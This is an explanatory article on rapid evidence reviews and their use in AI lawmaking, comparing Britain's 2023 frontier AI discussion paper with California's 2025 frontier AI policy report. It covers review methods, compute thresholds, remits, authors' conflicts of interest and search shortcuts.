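# Commissioned rapid evidence reviews and AI legislation

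## What a commissioned rapid evidence review is

A rapid evidence review is a summary of research that drops or simplifies steps of a systematic review to meet a deadline. In a systematic review, a team follows a published protocol, searches exhaustively and screens every study by stated criteria, which can take a year or more. Rapid reviews spread in health care, where officials facing an outbreak could not wait that long. The commissioner of a review is the government, minister, governor or official who orders and receives it. The commissioner sets the remit, meaning the questions the review must answer and the limits on what it may cover or recommend.

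This problem is worse for lawmakers who want to regulate AI, because the technology can change while a bill is in committee. The British government produced a summary of the evidence for the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023. California's governor asked three scholars for one in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill.

### The steps, and which ones go

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of a rapid review. In *A scoping review of rapid review methods* (2015), Tricco, Antony and colleagues described it as a synthesis in which reviewers simplify or omit parts of the systematic process to save time. Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of health research, provides detailed guidance. Three convenors of its rapid reviews group, Garritty, Hamel and Nussbaumer‐Streit, write in *Rapid Reviews* (2026) that a rapid review normally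 takes weeks to a few months, and six months at most.

If a health ministry asks whether closing schools slows an epidemic, the review team first writes a protocol that fixes the question, the kinds of study that count and the search method. Doing this before the search makes it harder to pick studies for their answers. The team then searches databases and may get several thousand titles, most of them irrelevant. Reviewers screen out the irrelevant ones, first by title and abstract and then by reading the full papers. They extract the results and details of each remaining study onto a standard form, and appraise how far flaws in its design could have biased the result. Finally, they synthesize the findings, either in prose or by meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of several studies.

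Cochrane's rapid guidance keeps all six steps and thins most of them.

| Step | Usual systematic review | Rapid review under Cochrane guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Full plan, public before the search starts | Shorter plan that lists the shortcuts; the team may revise it and log the changes |
| Search | Many databases and unpublished reports, few limits | At least two core databases; limits on date, language or study design, with reasons |
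| Screening | Two people judge every record | Two people judge a sample; one may do the rest |
| Extraction | Two people work independently | One person extracts the essential data, a second verifies |
| Appraisal | Two people rate each study independently | One person rates, a second verifies |
| Synthesis | Meta-analysis where the studies allow it | Prose at a minimum; meta-analysis if time permits |

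Rapid reviews therefore usually search less broadly and drop the second screener. Garritty and colleagues suggest that two people screen about 20% of the records and that one continue alone only if they agree closely, for example with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.80. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. For example, two screeners who each reject 90% of the records would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 95%, their kappa is 0.13 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.72, so the second screener has to stay. Garritty and colleagues add that kappa has known weaknesses and depends on how many relevant studies there are to find.

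They do not allow a team to skip appraisal, however short the time, and they ask reviewers to explain every departure from the standard method. By these criteria, a team that reads what it can in six weeks and keeps no record of its choices has not produced a rapid evidence review.

Rapid reviews vary more in practice than the table shows. *What are the best methodologies for rapid reviews of the research evidence* is itself a rapid review, yet its team searched eleven databases and two websites, accepted work in four languages and had two people screen independently. It found five systematic reviews and one randomised trial on the subject, and none of the five reviews was good enough to support firm conclusions. *Lessons learnt* records, for each step, whether its team followed the rapid guidance, adapted it or did the full version when reviewing travel and school measures during the Covid-19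 pandemic. A commissioner can therefore learn little about a review's methods from the label "rapid" alone. This matters because, according to *Paper 2*, a guide by researchers in the Cochrane group, policymakers will accept some loss of certainty in exchange for speed but still expect a rapid review to be nearly as valid as a systematic one.

### Other ways of advising a lawmaker

Governments also get advice on AI in other ways. An expert commission may draft legislation, which is judged by whether it would work as a statute. A public consultation collects the views of whoever chooses to respond. It can reveal that a proposal would bankrupt small firms or that a definition is unclear, but letters supporting a rule don't show that it works. A regularly updated scientific assessment, such as the International AI Safety Report, returns to the same broad questions in each edition, whereas a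 rapid review answers one commissioner's questions once, in time for a decision.

Actual reports seldom keep to one of these forms, and the two that matter most for AI legislation borrow from several.

### The British and Californian reports

The UK government both commissioned and wrote *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, which it published in late October 2023, a week before the summit. The paper has 45 pages and 279 notes, and names no individual writers. Eight outside experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, commented on it, but the government stated that the text did not represent their views or government policy. The paper concluded that AI was advancing fast, that experts disagreed about the dangers, and that the risks needed more research.

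Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the Californian report from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared in its final form on 17 June 2025, has 52 pages and credits 23 people. It concludes that the state should "trust but verify" by requiring developers to disclose more about their models and giving outsiders the means to check.

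The British and Californian reviews both combined existing research with other material. In Britain the main paper came with two companions. One drew partly on intelligence assessments, which outside readers cannot check, according to the government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The other, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), came from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on research. Its staff combined desk research with the opinions of more than 50 experts and added five scenarios for 2030. These scenarios are foresight, which imagines possible futures and cannot come from a literature search. In California the working group summarised research, wrote historical case studies on tobacco, energy and the early internet, and took its account of AI's abilities and risks largely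 from the international assessment. It then put a draft out for comment and received over 60 submissions. In the group's report, Bommasani and colleagues offer legislators principles rather than draft law, and decline to argue for or against any bill.

Neither team presented its document as a rapid review in the technical sense. The UK government called its text a discussion paper and asked readers to treat it as the start of a conversation. The Californians described theirs as a framework for policymaking that draws on broad evidence. Comparing them with the rapid-review method is still useful because both teams had an official waiting and more to read than time allowed, which is the situation the method exists for. The pace was also similar. GO-Science did its research between April and September 2023, and the Californian draft took under six months, although the final version took almost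 nine. An outsider can also use the method's six steps to check specific things, such as where a team searched, who decided what to leave out, and how the team judged the quality of what it included.

The comparison has limits, because Garritty and colleagues write for narrow questions about whether a treatment or measure works, with a defined population and something to compare it with. "What can these models do, and what might go wrong?" is a much broader question, closer to those suited to what they call a rapid scoping or "big picture" review, which maps how much evidence exists. Bommasani and colleagues add that the science of testing AI is too young for policymakers to rely on randomised trials as doctors do, so simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparison must also count as evidence. That is a fair reason to admit more kinds of evidence, but it doesn't excuse a team from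 reporting how it found and chose that evidence.

### Frontier models, training compute and thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The UK government defined "frontier AI" as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced models. In 2023 that meant mainly the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The definition excluded AlphaFold, which is powerful but narrow. Bommasani and colleagues start from foundation models, the expensive general-purpose models that other companies build products on, and call the most capable of these the frontier. Under both definitions, the models that qualify change as the technology advances. That is suitable for a discussion paper, but legislators look for a criterion they can quantify, because companies need to know whether a law applies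 to them and "most capable" does not settle that.

They have most often counted training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second and measures the speed of a machine.) A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26, and 10,000 such chips running without pause would need about 116 days. According to the web edition of the UK government's paper *Frontier AI*, training compute grew 55-million-fold in a decade, mostly because developers spent more money on it.

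Laws can use such a count by setting a threshold, which Bommasani and colleagues define as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a set value gets more scrutiny. Such rules are common outside AI. For example, American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision. For AI, the EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, set one of 10^26. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, included a threshold of $100 million in training cost.

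Compute has the practical advantage that developers can estimate it before training begins and prepare for the duties that will follow, whereas test results exist only once there is a model to test, and the number of users is known only after release. The number of employees is a poor measure because small companies can build very influential models; Bommasani and colleagues give the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. But compute is an indirect measure of danger, and the relationship between the two changes over time. The UK government cited research suggesting that better algorithms had roughly halved the compute needed for a given performance each year. If that rate held, a model as able as one that took 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, well below a threshold set for the earlier model. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise against using compute alone.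 They prefer it as an easy first filter for deciding which developers to examine more closely, and they want lawmakers to be able to change the metric as well as the number.

### Timeline, April 2023 to December 2026

Timing limits what either report could have influenced. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, the California Senate passed SB 53, then a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI developers, on 28 May 2025. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act, on the safety of frontier models, on 12 June. The final Californian report came out on 17 June, so neither vote could have relied on it, though both came after the public draft in March.

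The UK government's web page *Frontier AI* (2023) gives 25 October 2023 as the package's publication date, but the government's press release refers to Thursday 26 October. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) dates the summit to 1 and 2 November. In 2025, officials added GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* to the package as a third annex, warning that its authors had worked quickly for the summit and might have missed evidence. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updated that report. The dates for state laws in 2026 and after come from an article in The Paypers, "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026).

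| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April–September 2023 | GO-Science does the research for its paper on future risks |
| 25–26 October 2023 | The UK government publishes *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* and two companion papers |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and requests the Californian report |
| 18 March 2025 | The Californian working group releases its draft |
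| 8 April 2025 | Deadline for public comments on the draft |
| 28 April 2025 | The UK government adds the scenarios report as Annex C |
| 28 May 2025 | The California Senate passes SB 53 |
| 12 June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| 17 June 2025 | The final Californian report appears |
| January 2026 | SB 53 comes into force |
| 15 June 2026 | The UK government publishes updated scenarios |
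| December 2026 | Registration is open for large developers in New York; the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

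## Setting the question, the remit and the deadline

Before the search begins, the commissioner decides how many questions to ask, whether to ask for advice as well as facts, when the answer is due, who will own the text, and whether to publish it. Good review methods cannot make up for a bad choice at this stage, because even a careful search will find the wrong evidence if the question is wrong.

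With a single narrow question, a review team knows what to search for. If a minister asks whether outside testers find dangers in AI models that the developers' own tests miss, reviewers can say in advance which studies would count, and readers can check later whether the question was answered. But a lawmaker drafting a bill has to decide many things at once, such as which companies to cover and what they must disclose, and a good answer on one point helps little with the others. A review that tries to cover them all has to treat each in less depth, since a team with six months and twelve questions has about two weeks for each.

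Asking reviewers only to describe the evidence keeps them to questions that evidence can settle. Evidence can't settle how much risk a society should accept in return for faster innovation, and experts on machine learning have no special authority on that question. But someone must still turn the evidence into a rule, and if the reviewers don't, people who know the evidence less well will. This is a reason to ask reviewers at least to set out the options and the drawbacks of each.

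Tying the deadline to an event, such as a summit or a vote, guarantees that someone will be waiting for the review and stops the authors from continually adding material. But the date doesn't depend on how much there is to read. With an open deadline, the authors can circulate a draft and include new results, though the legislature may decide before the review is finished.

Officials who write in the government's name can draw on secret material and know what ministers need, but readers will suspect them of defending decisions that ministers have already made. Outside scholars can contradict the commissioner more easily but are also easier to ignore. A paper can be franker if it is kept private, but then outsiders cannot find its mistakes. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) called publishing the British government's analysis of AI risks a "highly unusual step", which suggests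 that officials normally keep such work to themselves.

### A paper for a summit

In Britain, the summit determined the deadline. GO-Science finished its six months of research in September 2023, the month in which the government began formal talks about the summit with other countries and AI companies. In the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), GO-Science thanked the experts it had consulted for contributing "often with unreasonable deadlines". It also admitted that, because of the pace, many of its references were preprints (papers released before peer review) and it had not done justice to some important considerations. It wanted more on the behavioural and social sciences, and on side effects such as energy use.

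A delegate who first saw the package on Thursday 26 October, the date given in the UK government's press release, had three full working days to read it before the summit opened.

The main paper lists useful things AI models can do, but it concentrates on evidence for risks. In its introduction, the UK government states that it "believes more research into AI risk is needed" and that the report explains why. Reviewers who follow a protocol reach their conclusion last, whereas this paper set out to explain a conclusion already reached. The authors add in the introduction that they discuss risks in order to spur action against them.

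This is hard to reconcile with the notice, which GO-Science's paper also carries, that the text is not government policy. The notice is useful because it lets officials publish contested claims before ministers have decided anything, and lets foreign delegates discuss the evidence without seeming to endorse British plans. But a paper that opens by stating what the government believes is not a neutral description, whatever its legal status.

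The government also announced a policy that day. Sunak told an audience at the Royal Society that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. A paper calling for more research suited that position. This doesn't show that officials bent the findings, since experts did disagree about the risks. But when a commissioner releases the evidence and the policy on the same day, it is hard for outsiders to tell which came first.

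### A report after a veto

California's commission grew out of Senator Scott Wiener's failed bill, SB 1047. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to turn off models under their direct control. The attorney general could have held developers liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power for training and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the field, according to Governor Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). Newsom returned the bill unsigned on 29 September 2024.

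Newsom objected mainly to the bill's choice of which models to cover. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone used that system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

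Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he thought California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define that phrase, but presumably he meant measuring how the abilities of AI models have changed and estimating where they are heading. Wiener rejected the implication that his bill lacked evidence. In a statement on the California State Senate website, he replied that leading AI experts had crafted it, and complained that the governor faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough.

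The request to the three academics went out the same day. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024) gives their instructions in one sentence. They were to help California "develop workable guardrails" for deploying generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, focusing on a science-based trajectory analysis of frontier models, their capabilities and their risks. The request largely presupposed that California should regulate, but left open how.

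The announcement gave no delivery date. The closest it came was a promise that Newsom would keep working on the matter with the legislature in its next session. His office announced the draft in *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025) on 18 March 2025, 170 days after the veto. The final report followed on 17 June, 261 days after the veto. The 91 days between the draft and the final report left time for public comments and for evidence that developers published in April and May. A summit deadline in March would have excluded that evidence.

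By the time the final report came out, President Trump was pushing a spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The governor's office announced the report under the title *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), presenting it as part of a fight with Washington. The scholars had written in their own names and taken no side on any bill, but the office that commissioned their work chose how the public first heard of it.

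### What the remits left out

Bommasani and colleagues say that they do not cover the effects of AI on work, the environmental effects of data centres, or the full range of specific ways in which people could misuse AI. They justify this scope by their understanding of Newsom's request. His staff may have told them more in private, but the public announcement offered only that one sentence. Some people who commented on the draft found the remit unclear, and others proposed what the report's scope and purpose should be.

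The state was dealing with some of the missing subjects elsewhere. When it announced the commission, Governor Gavin Newsom's office also promised talks with labour groups and companies about using generative AI at work. Newsom had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, several of them against particular misuses such as sexually explicit deepfakes and deceptive election material. The announcement contained nothing comparable on the environmental effects of data centres. The governor could easily have added a sentence to the remit saying which office was handling each subject, so that commenters had less to guess.

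The British authors also narrowed the scope themselves. GO-Science did not discuss present harms such as misinformation in detail, saying that good publications already covered them, and it left out policy responses. The main paper excluded narrow systems such as AlphaFold and acknowledged that it omitted many risks.

These limits did not quite match the event for which the government wrote the paper. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the meeting, said that some narrow systems might have dangerous capabilities and belonged on the agenda. The main paper had little about those systems, but it did cover harms to society, which the organisers had placed outside the summit's two main themes of misuse and loss of control.

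### How a definition can settle part of the answer

GO-Science wrote that it was using "the government's chosen definition" of frontier AI, so the commissioner had decided what the subject was. Defining the subject as the most capable models focuses a review on the few companies that can afford to build them, on harms that grow with a model's abilities, and on evidence from capability tests and forecasts. A simple scoring program that wrongly refuses people welfare payments falls outside the definition, however many people it hurts, so a review that uses the definition can find nothing about that harm.

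The definition was also hard to apply. It requires a model to match or exceed the most advanced models of its day, so those models would seem to meet it already. But GO-Science wrote elsewhere in the same paper that future systems would need better memory, planning and accuracy to "fully meet the definition".

Critics attacked the focus before the summit began, although they criticised the event and the government's strategy more than the paper. In Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), more than 100 civil society organisations told the Prime Minister in a letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most. The signatories objected to speculation about remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules", and wrote that millions of people were already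 experiencing the harms. UNI Global Union, an international union federation, also publicised the letter.

In its introduction to the summit, the UK government replied that it did not mean to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation. It considered these "best addressed" by each country's domestic policy and by international processes already under way, such as those at the OECD and the Council of Europe, whereas dangers at the frontier of AI needed an urgent international conversation. It also included election disruption, bias, crime and online safety in the summit's discussions.

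That answer is reasonable if the other processes have the people and money to do their share. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), taken four weeks after the summit, an official told peers that the government had a central team considering all AI risks, not just those at the frontier. A committee member asked for the team's budget. The official did not know it, though the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, could say that the government had committed about £400 million in total to the AI Safety Institute, its new body for testing frontier models. The missing figure gave the critics no reassurance, though it does not prove neglect. Camrose conceded that the government's emphasis had shifted towards safety during 2023, but insisted that safety and innovation were not alternatives.

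In its report on large language models, the House of Lords (2024) committee concluded that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". Its complaint differed from that of the unions and campaigners because the committee wanted more attention to economic opportunity as well as to immediate harms. Donelan (2024), then Technology Secretary, answered that the summit had focused on frontier AI because international agreement on it was critical, and that the government's overall approach was proportionate and "pro-innovation".

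Later evidence favours the government on one point, because some of the risks that critics dismissed as speculative became less so within two years. Bommasani and colleagues cite an April 2025 report in which OpenAI judged its models to be close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The complaint about present harms still stands, however, because it never depended on the remote dangers being unreal.

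In California, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it regulated models by size and ignored how they were used, yet he then asked his experts to study frontier models, which are mostly large. Some commenters on the draft argued for regulating AI by its uses, and the working group listed their suggestions among topics outside its scope. In the final report's chapter on thresholds, Bommasani and colleagues consider counting a model's commercial users and asking whether people rely on it in areas such as hiring or health. But they do not devote a section to the choice Newsom had raised in his veto message, between basing rules on the model and basing them on its use.

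## Choosing the authors and declaring their interests

The choice of authors affects how quickly a review appears, who answers for its mistakes, whether opponents will believe it, and how freely the writers can contradict the official who ordered it. It also affects what readers can find out about the writers' interests, meaning any money, jobs or earlier commitments that the conclusions could help or harm. The UK government published its paper without naming the writers. Newsom picked three scholars, who brought in twenty colleagues and published everyone's names.

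### A paper without named writers

Outsiders had to guess who wrote the UK government's discussion paper. The Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects scientists' comments for journalists, attributed it to GO-Science in *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*. It may have confused the main paper with the companion paper that GO-Science wrote. In the same collection, Stuart Armstrong, who co-founded the startup Aligned AI, called it "the government report".

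Whoever wrote the paper, the responsible department had little expertise of its own to draw on. Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Safety Institute, recalled in a progress report for the institute that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had just one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023, four months before the paper came out. The department presumably recruited quickly, borrowed people or relied on generalists, but readers can't tell which.

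The main argument for leaving officials' names off a paper is that ministers usually answer for what officials write. The British paper carried a notice that it was not government policy, which weakened that argument. Ministers could disown any sentence, the outside reviewers had "only provided comments", and there was no named writer to defend the text. The companion paper was somewhat better, because GO-Science referred readers to its acknowledgements for details of the experts who had contributed. But a list of contributors doesn't show who settled any disagreements between them.

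The British government chose a scholar, Yoshua Bengio, who had been one of the paper's eight reviewers, to lead its next review, an international assessment. It announced the commission in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), published on the last day of the summit. When the assessment came out in 2025, the government stated that academics had written it, with "no industry or government influence over the content". The government was vouching for a report it had published itself, but the writers had put their names to the report, and any of them could have contradicted the claim in public.

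### Twenty-three names from a few institutions

The Californian report lists every contributor with a role and an institution.

| Role | Stanford | Berkeley | Carnegie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-leads | Fei-Fei Li | Jennifer Tour Chayes | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar |
| Lead writers | Rishi Bommasani | none | Scott Singer |
| Senior advisors | Daniel Ho, Percy Liang | Dawn Song, Joseph Gonzalez | Jonathan Zittrain (also Harvard) |
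| Writing and editing group | 10 people | 2 people | 1 person |
| Total | 14 | 5 | 4 |

Newsom named only the three co-leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024) says that they would work with input from scholars at their own institutions, so his choices largely determined where the other twenty people came from. Nobody on the list is shown with a company, trade union or campaign group as their affiliation. Such groups could comment on the draft, but only after the authors had decided what to put in it.

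Naming the writers makes it easier, up to a point, to hold them to account for the report. The recommended citation begins with Bommasani and Singer and ends with the co-leads, so the most famous people do not get the credit for the writing. But Bommasani and colleagues say that contributions from the writing and editing group "varied" and included drafting, editing and analysing feedback, so a reader who finds a mistake in the chapter on thresholds can't tell who wrote it.

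The scholars also state that they acted in their own capacity and that the report does not represent their institutions' positions. This keeps Stanford from seeming to endorse the report, but it does not show how independent they were of the governor. *Joint California Summit on Generative AI*, a page from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which Li co-directed, lists Newsom, Li and Chayes as speakers at an earlier event. It also lists Jason Elliott, then Newsom's deputy chief of staff. Elliott later reviewed the draft report, and the acknowledgements give no affiliation for him. A governor's current or former aide may be a very useful reviewer, but the public should know about his connection to the governor.

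Outside scholars weren't obviously slower than officials. On 11 December 2024, 73 days after the veto, the co-leads wrote that the group was beginning its work with a draft, which they promised for the first quarter of 2025. They published it 97 days after that announcement. GO-Science had needed about six months for its research alone. The Californians had an advantage, since several had already published on the subjects they were asked about.

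### Appointing an opponent of the vetoed bill

Li had opposed SB 1047, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported on the day of the veto. *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Jacobin, describes her part in the campaign against the bill. She had argued in *Fortune* that its "kill switch", the requirement that developers be able to turn off their models, would effectively destroy the open-source AI community, whose members share models for others to modify. Lovely called this claim false. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and other members of Congress cited Li's article prominently in their statements on the bill.

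An appointment like Li's can strengthen a review. If someone who fought the last bill signs a report in favour of mandatory disclosure, companies can't easily dismiss it as the work of people who always wanted regulation. Wiener used this argument himself at a hearing on SB 53 on 16 July 2025. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), records him telling colleagues that the working group had included one of the most vocal opponents of SB 1047. He did not give a name, but presumably meant Li. After the legislature passed SB 53, his office again relied on the group's standing, describing its members in *What They Are Saying* as some of the world's leading AI experts.

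Some evidence suggests that the industry treated the report with respect. When the draft came out, Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told CalMatters (2025) that the authors had taken great care to survey existing laws, which would help the state avoid duplicating them. At the July hearing, no opponent of SB 53 attacked the report or its authors, and the committee chair said the line of opponents was shorter than the year before.

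But the same trade association opposed SB 53 at that hearing, as did the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress. The Bay Area Council, a business group, brought the three co-leads to its headquarters on 15 July to celebrate the report, according to its *Council Hosts Release of Landmark AI Report*. The next morning its representative told the committee that it opposed the bill. Business groups could welcome the report and still oppose the bill because the report endorsed no bill. Li's name may have protected the report from attack, but there is little sign that it won votes or goodwill for legislation. A simpler explanation for SB 53 having fewer opponents than SB 1047 is that Wiener had dropped the liability for harms that companies most disliked in the earlier bill.

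Appointing an opponent could also have made the bill's supporters distrust the report. Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel’s Report* (2025) described how some safety groups backed the proposals while other critics wanted tougher rules. Jonathan Mehta Stein of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy told CalMatters that the draft mainly urged the state to wait and see. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had endorsed SB 1047, called it progress but wanted more specific proposals. These critics objected more to the draft's recommendations than to its authors. It probably helped that Li was one of many authors, not all of whom shared her views. Song, for example, had co-written a 2024 article in *Science* with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton on managing extreme risks from AI.

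### Commercial and institutional ties

On 13 September 2024, 16 days before Newsom announced Li's appointment, her startup World Labs said it had raised $230 million to build AI that understands the three-dimensional physical world. According to Reuters' *'AI godmother' Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup* (2024), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the initial funding jointly with two others, and the investors included the venture arms of the chipmakers AMD, Intel and Nvidia.

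Andreessen Horowitz had campaigned against SB 1047. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, announced the investment with Wang in *What’s In a World?* (Casado and Wang, 2024). Fortune (2024) called him a "particularly forceful voice" among the venture capitalists opposed to the bill. He said, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?"

Li had founded an AI company whose investor had fought the bill that her report was meant to improve on. That is a conflict of interest whether or not it affected the report. Nothing in the public record shows that the investor influenced the report, and its advice against setting thresholds by number of employees arguably went against the interests of startups, which have few employees. But Bommasani and colleagues accept that exemptions for small businesses may be appropriate where lawmakers want to encourage startups.

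Lovely complained that neither *Fortune* nor the politicians who cited Li's article had mentioned her company. The working group's December update and final report also introduce her by her Stanford position without mentioning the company, and the final report has no declaration of interests in its front matter or appendix. When the report came out, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) likewise introduced the three co-leads by their academic and institutional posts. The group's statement that members acted in their own capacity doesn't address Lovely's concern about money, because it is about the views of their universities.

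The funding was public, and anyone could have found it by searching for Li's name, but few legislators will research 23 people before reading a report. One sentence about World Labs would have saved them the search and let the authors explain how they handled the conflict, for example whether Li had stood aside from any chapter.

Universities have interests too. *Working the Refs*, by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that investigates technology companies, notes that Google and Microsoft back Stanford HAI and that Li used to work at Google. Corporate funding is a weaker tie than founding a company, because a professor doesn't gain personally when a donor's legal costs fall. But it may still make scholars reluctant to offend a donor, and since 14 of the 23 contributors were at Stanford, the university's funding deserved a mention.

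Cuéllar's best-documented ties to an AI developer came later. In January 2026, seven months after the final report, Anthropic (2026) announced that he had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, and cited his work for California. Trustees have no financial stake in the company, but later that year Anthropic hired Cuéllar as its first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of policy and government relations, and he left the trust. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar* also lists seats on the boards of Inflection AI, an AI company, and LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. It gives no starting dates, so it doesn't show whether he held either seat while working on the report.

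Cuéllar helped advise a state on how to regulate companies like Anthropic, then went to work for one in 2026. A declaration in June 2025 could not have included that job, and taking it doesn't show that he favoured Anthropic a year earlier. A commissioner who wants to avoid such moves can ask authors to agree to a waiting period before joining a company that the review concerns. Some good candidates would refuse, especially in a field where the companies employ so many of the experts.

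### How often the report cites its own contributors

Authors can also have an interest in their own earlier research, and counting citations gives a rough measure of how far they relied on it. Each of the 145 numbered entries in the Californian report's reference list counts once if at least one of the report's 23 contributors is an author. Works written only by outside reviewers or by colleagues who had no part in the report don't count.

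By this rule, 21 of the 145 entries (about 14%) are the contributors' own. Bommasani is an author of 15 of them, about 10% of the whole list. The other six involve Song, Cuéllar, Singer, Zittrain, Ian Klaus and Anka Reuel, one each.

The share would be higher among studies of AI alone, because the list also includes statutes, newspaper articles and histories of tobacco regulation. Some of the 21 support central parts of the argument. To support the claim that AI testing is immature, Bommasani and colleagues cite a paper by Bommasani, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Angelina Wang and others. For their account of evidence-based AI policy, they cite an article by eight of the contributors, including all three co-leads. Bommasani is an author of two of the four works they cite for the advice to use training compute only as a first filter. In the same chapter, they write that they "agree with Nelson et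 al.", who include Bommasani, that no single threshold is adequate.

None of this shows that the cited work is wrong. Newsom wanted experts, and experts on a young subject have usually written a good part of its literature. The count also has no benchmark, since nobody has established what share another equally qualified team would have produced. Two of the four works on compute come from outsiders, so the advice doesn't depend on Bommasani alone. To find out whether the authors favoured their own side, someone would have to search the literature independently for good studies they left out.

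The count also doesn't measure how heavily the authors used each source. The Californians relied heavily on the International AI Safety Report, but it counts as a single entry. Bommasani, Raji, Liang and Song are among its authors, so when the two reports agree, a legislator has less independent confirmation than two separate author lists would suggest. Readers can discover this overlap in the Californian report, but they can't check the British paper's 279 notes for the same problem without knowing who wrote the paper.

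## Shortcuts in searching and screening, and what they cost

Once a team knows its question and deadline, it has to decide which work to leave undone. Most of the time in a review goes on reading. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* estimates that one person needs 0.9 minutes to judge an abstract, 7 minutes to judge a full paper and 53 minutes to extract its data. Suppose a search returns 5,000 records, of which 200 deserve a full reading and 40 end up in the review. One person then needs about 75 hours for the abstracts, 23 for the full papers and 35 for extraction, and having a second person repeat everything independently doubles those hours. A team therefore saves the most time by having fewer records to read or fewer people reading them.

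Researchers have tested some of these shortcuts but hardly tested others. *Paper 2* acknowledges that few empirical data exist to guide the choice, and most of them come from medicine.

### A narrower question and a shorter search

Narrowing the question saves time at every later step. In the example above, halving the number of records saves each screener about 37 hours on abstracts alone. Garritty and colleagues recommend no more than seven primary outcomes, including at least one measure of benefit and one of harm. The main danger is that the review may be thorough but cover too little of what a legislator has to decide.

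Searching fewer databases misses studies, but that matters to a commissioner only if the answer changes. Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the validity of abbreviated literature searches for rapid reviews*, therefore planned a non-inferiority study that would compare conclusions, not just the number of studies found. Such a study tests whether an abbreviated search is worse than a comprehensive one by more than a margin fixed in advance. They published fairly reassuring results in 2018. In most cases, searching at least two databases, or one database plus the reference lists of the papers found there, led to conclusions in the same direction as a comprehensive search. However, those conclusions can still be based on much less evidence.

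Affengruber, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening*, tried a harsher combination of shortcuts. They used three Cochrane reviews still in progress, so nobody knew which studies the Cochrane teams would include. For each topic they ran one very short search of PubMed, the main free database of medical research. Three people then separately screened the results and checked reference lists, which made nine rapid reviews in all. The researchers then asked the Cochrane authors what they would have concluded from the studies each person had found.

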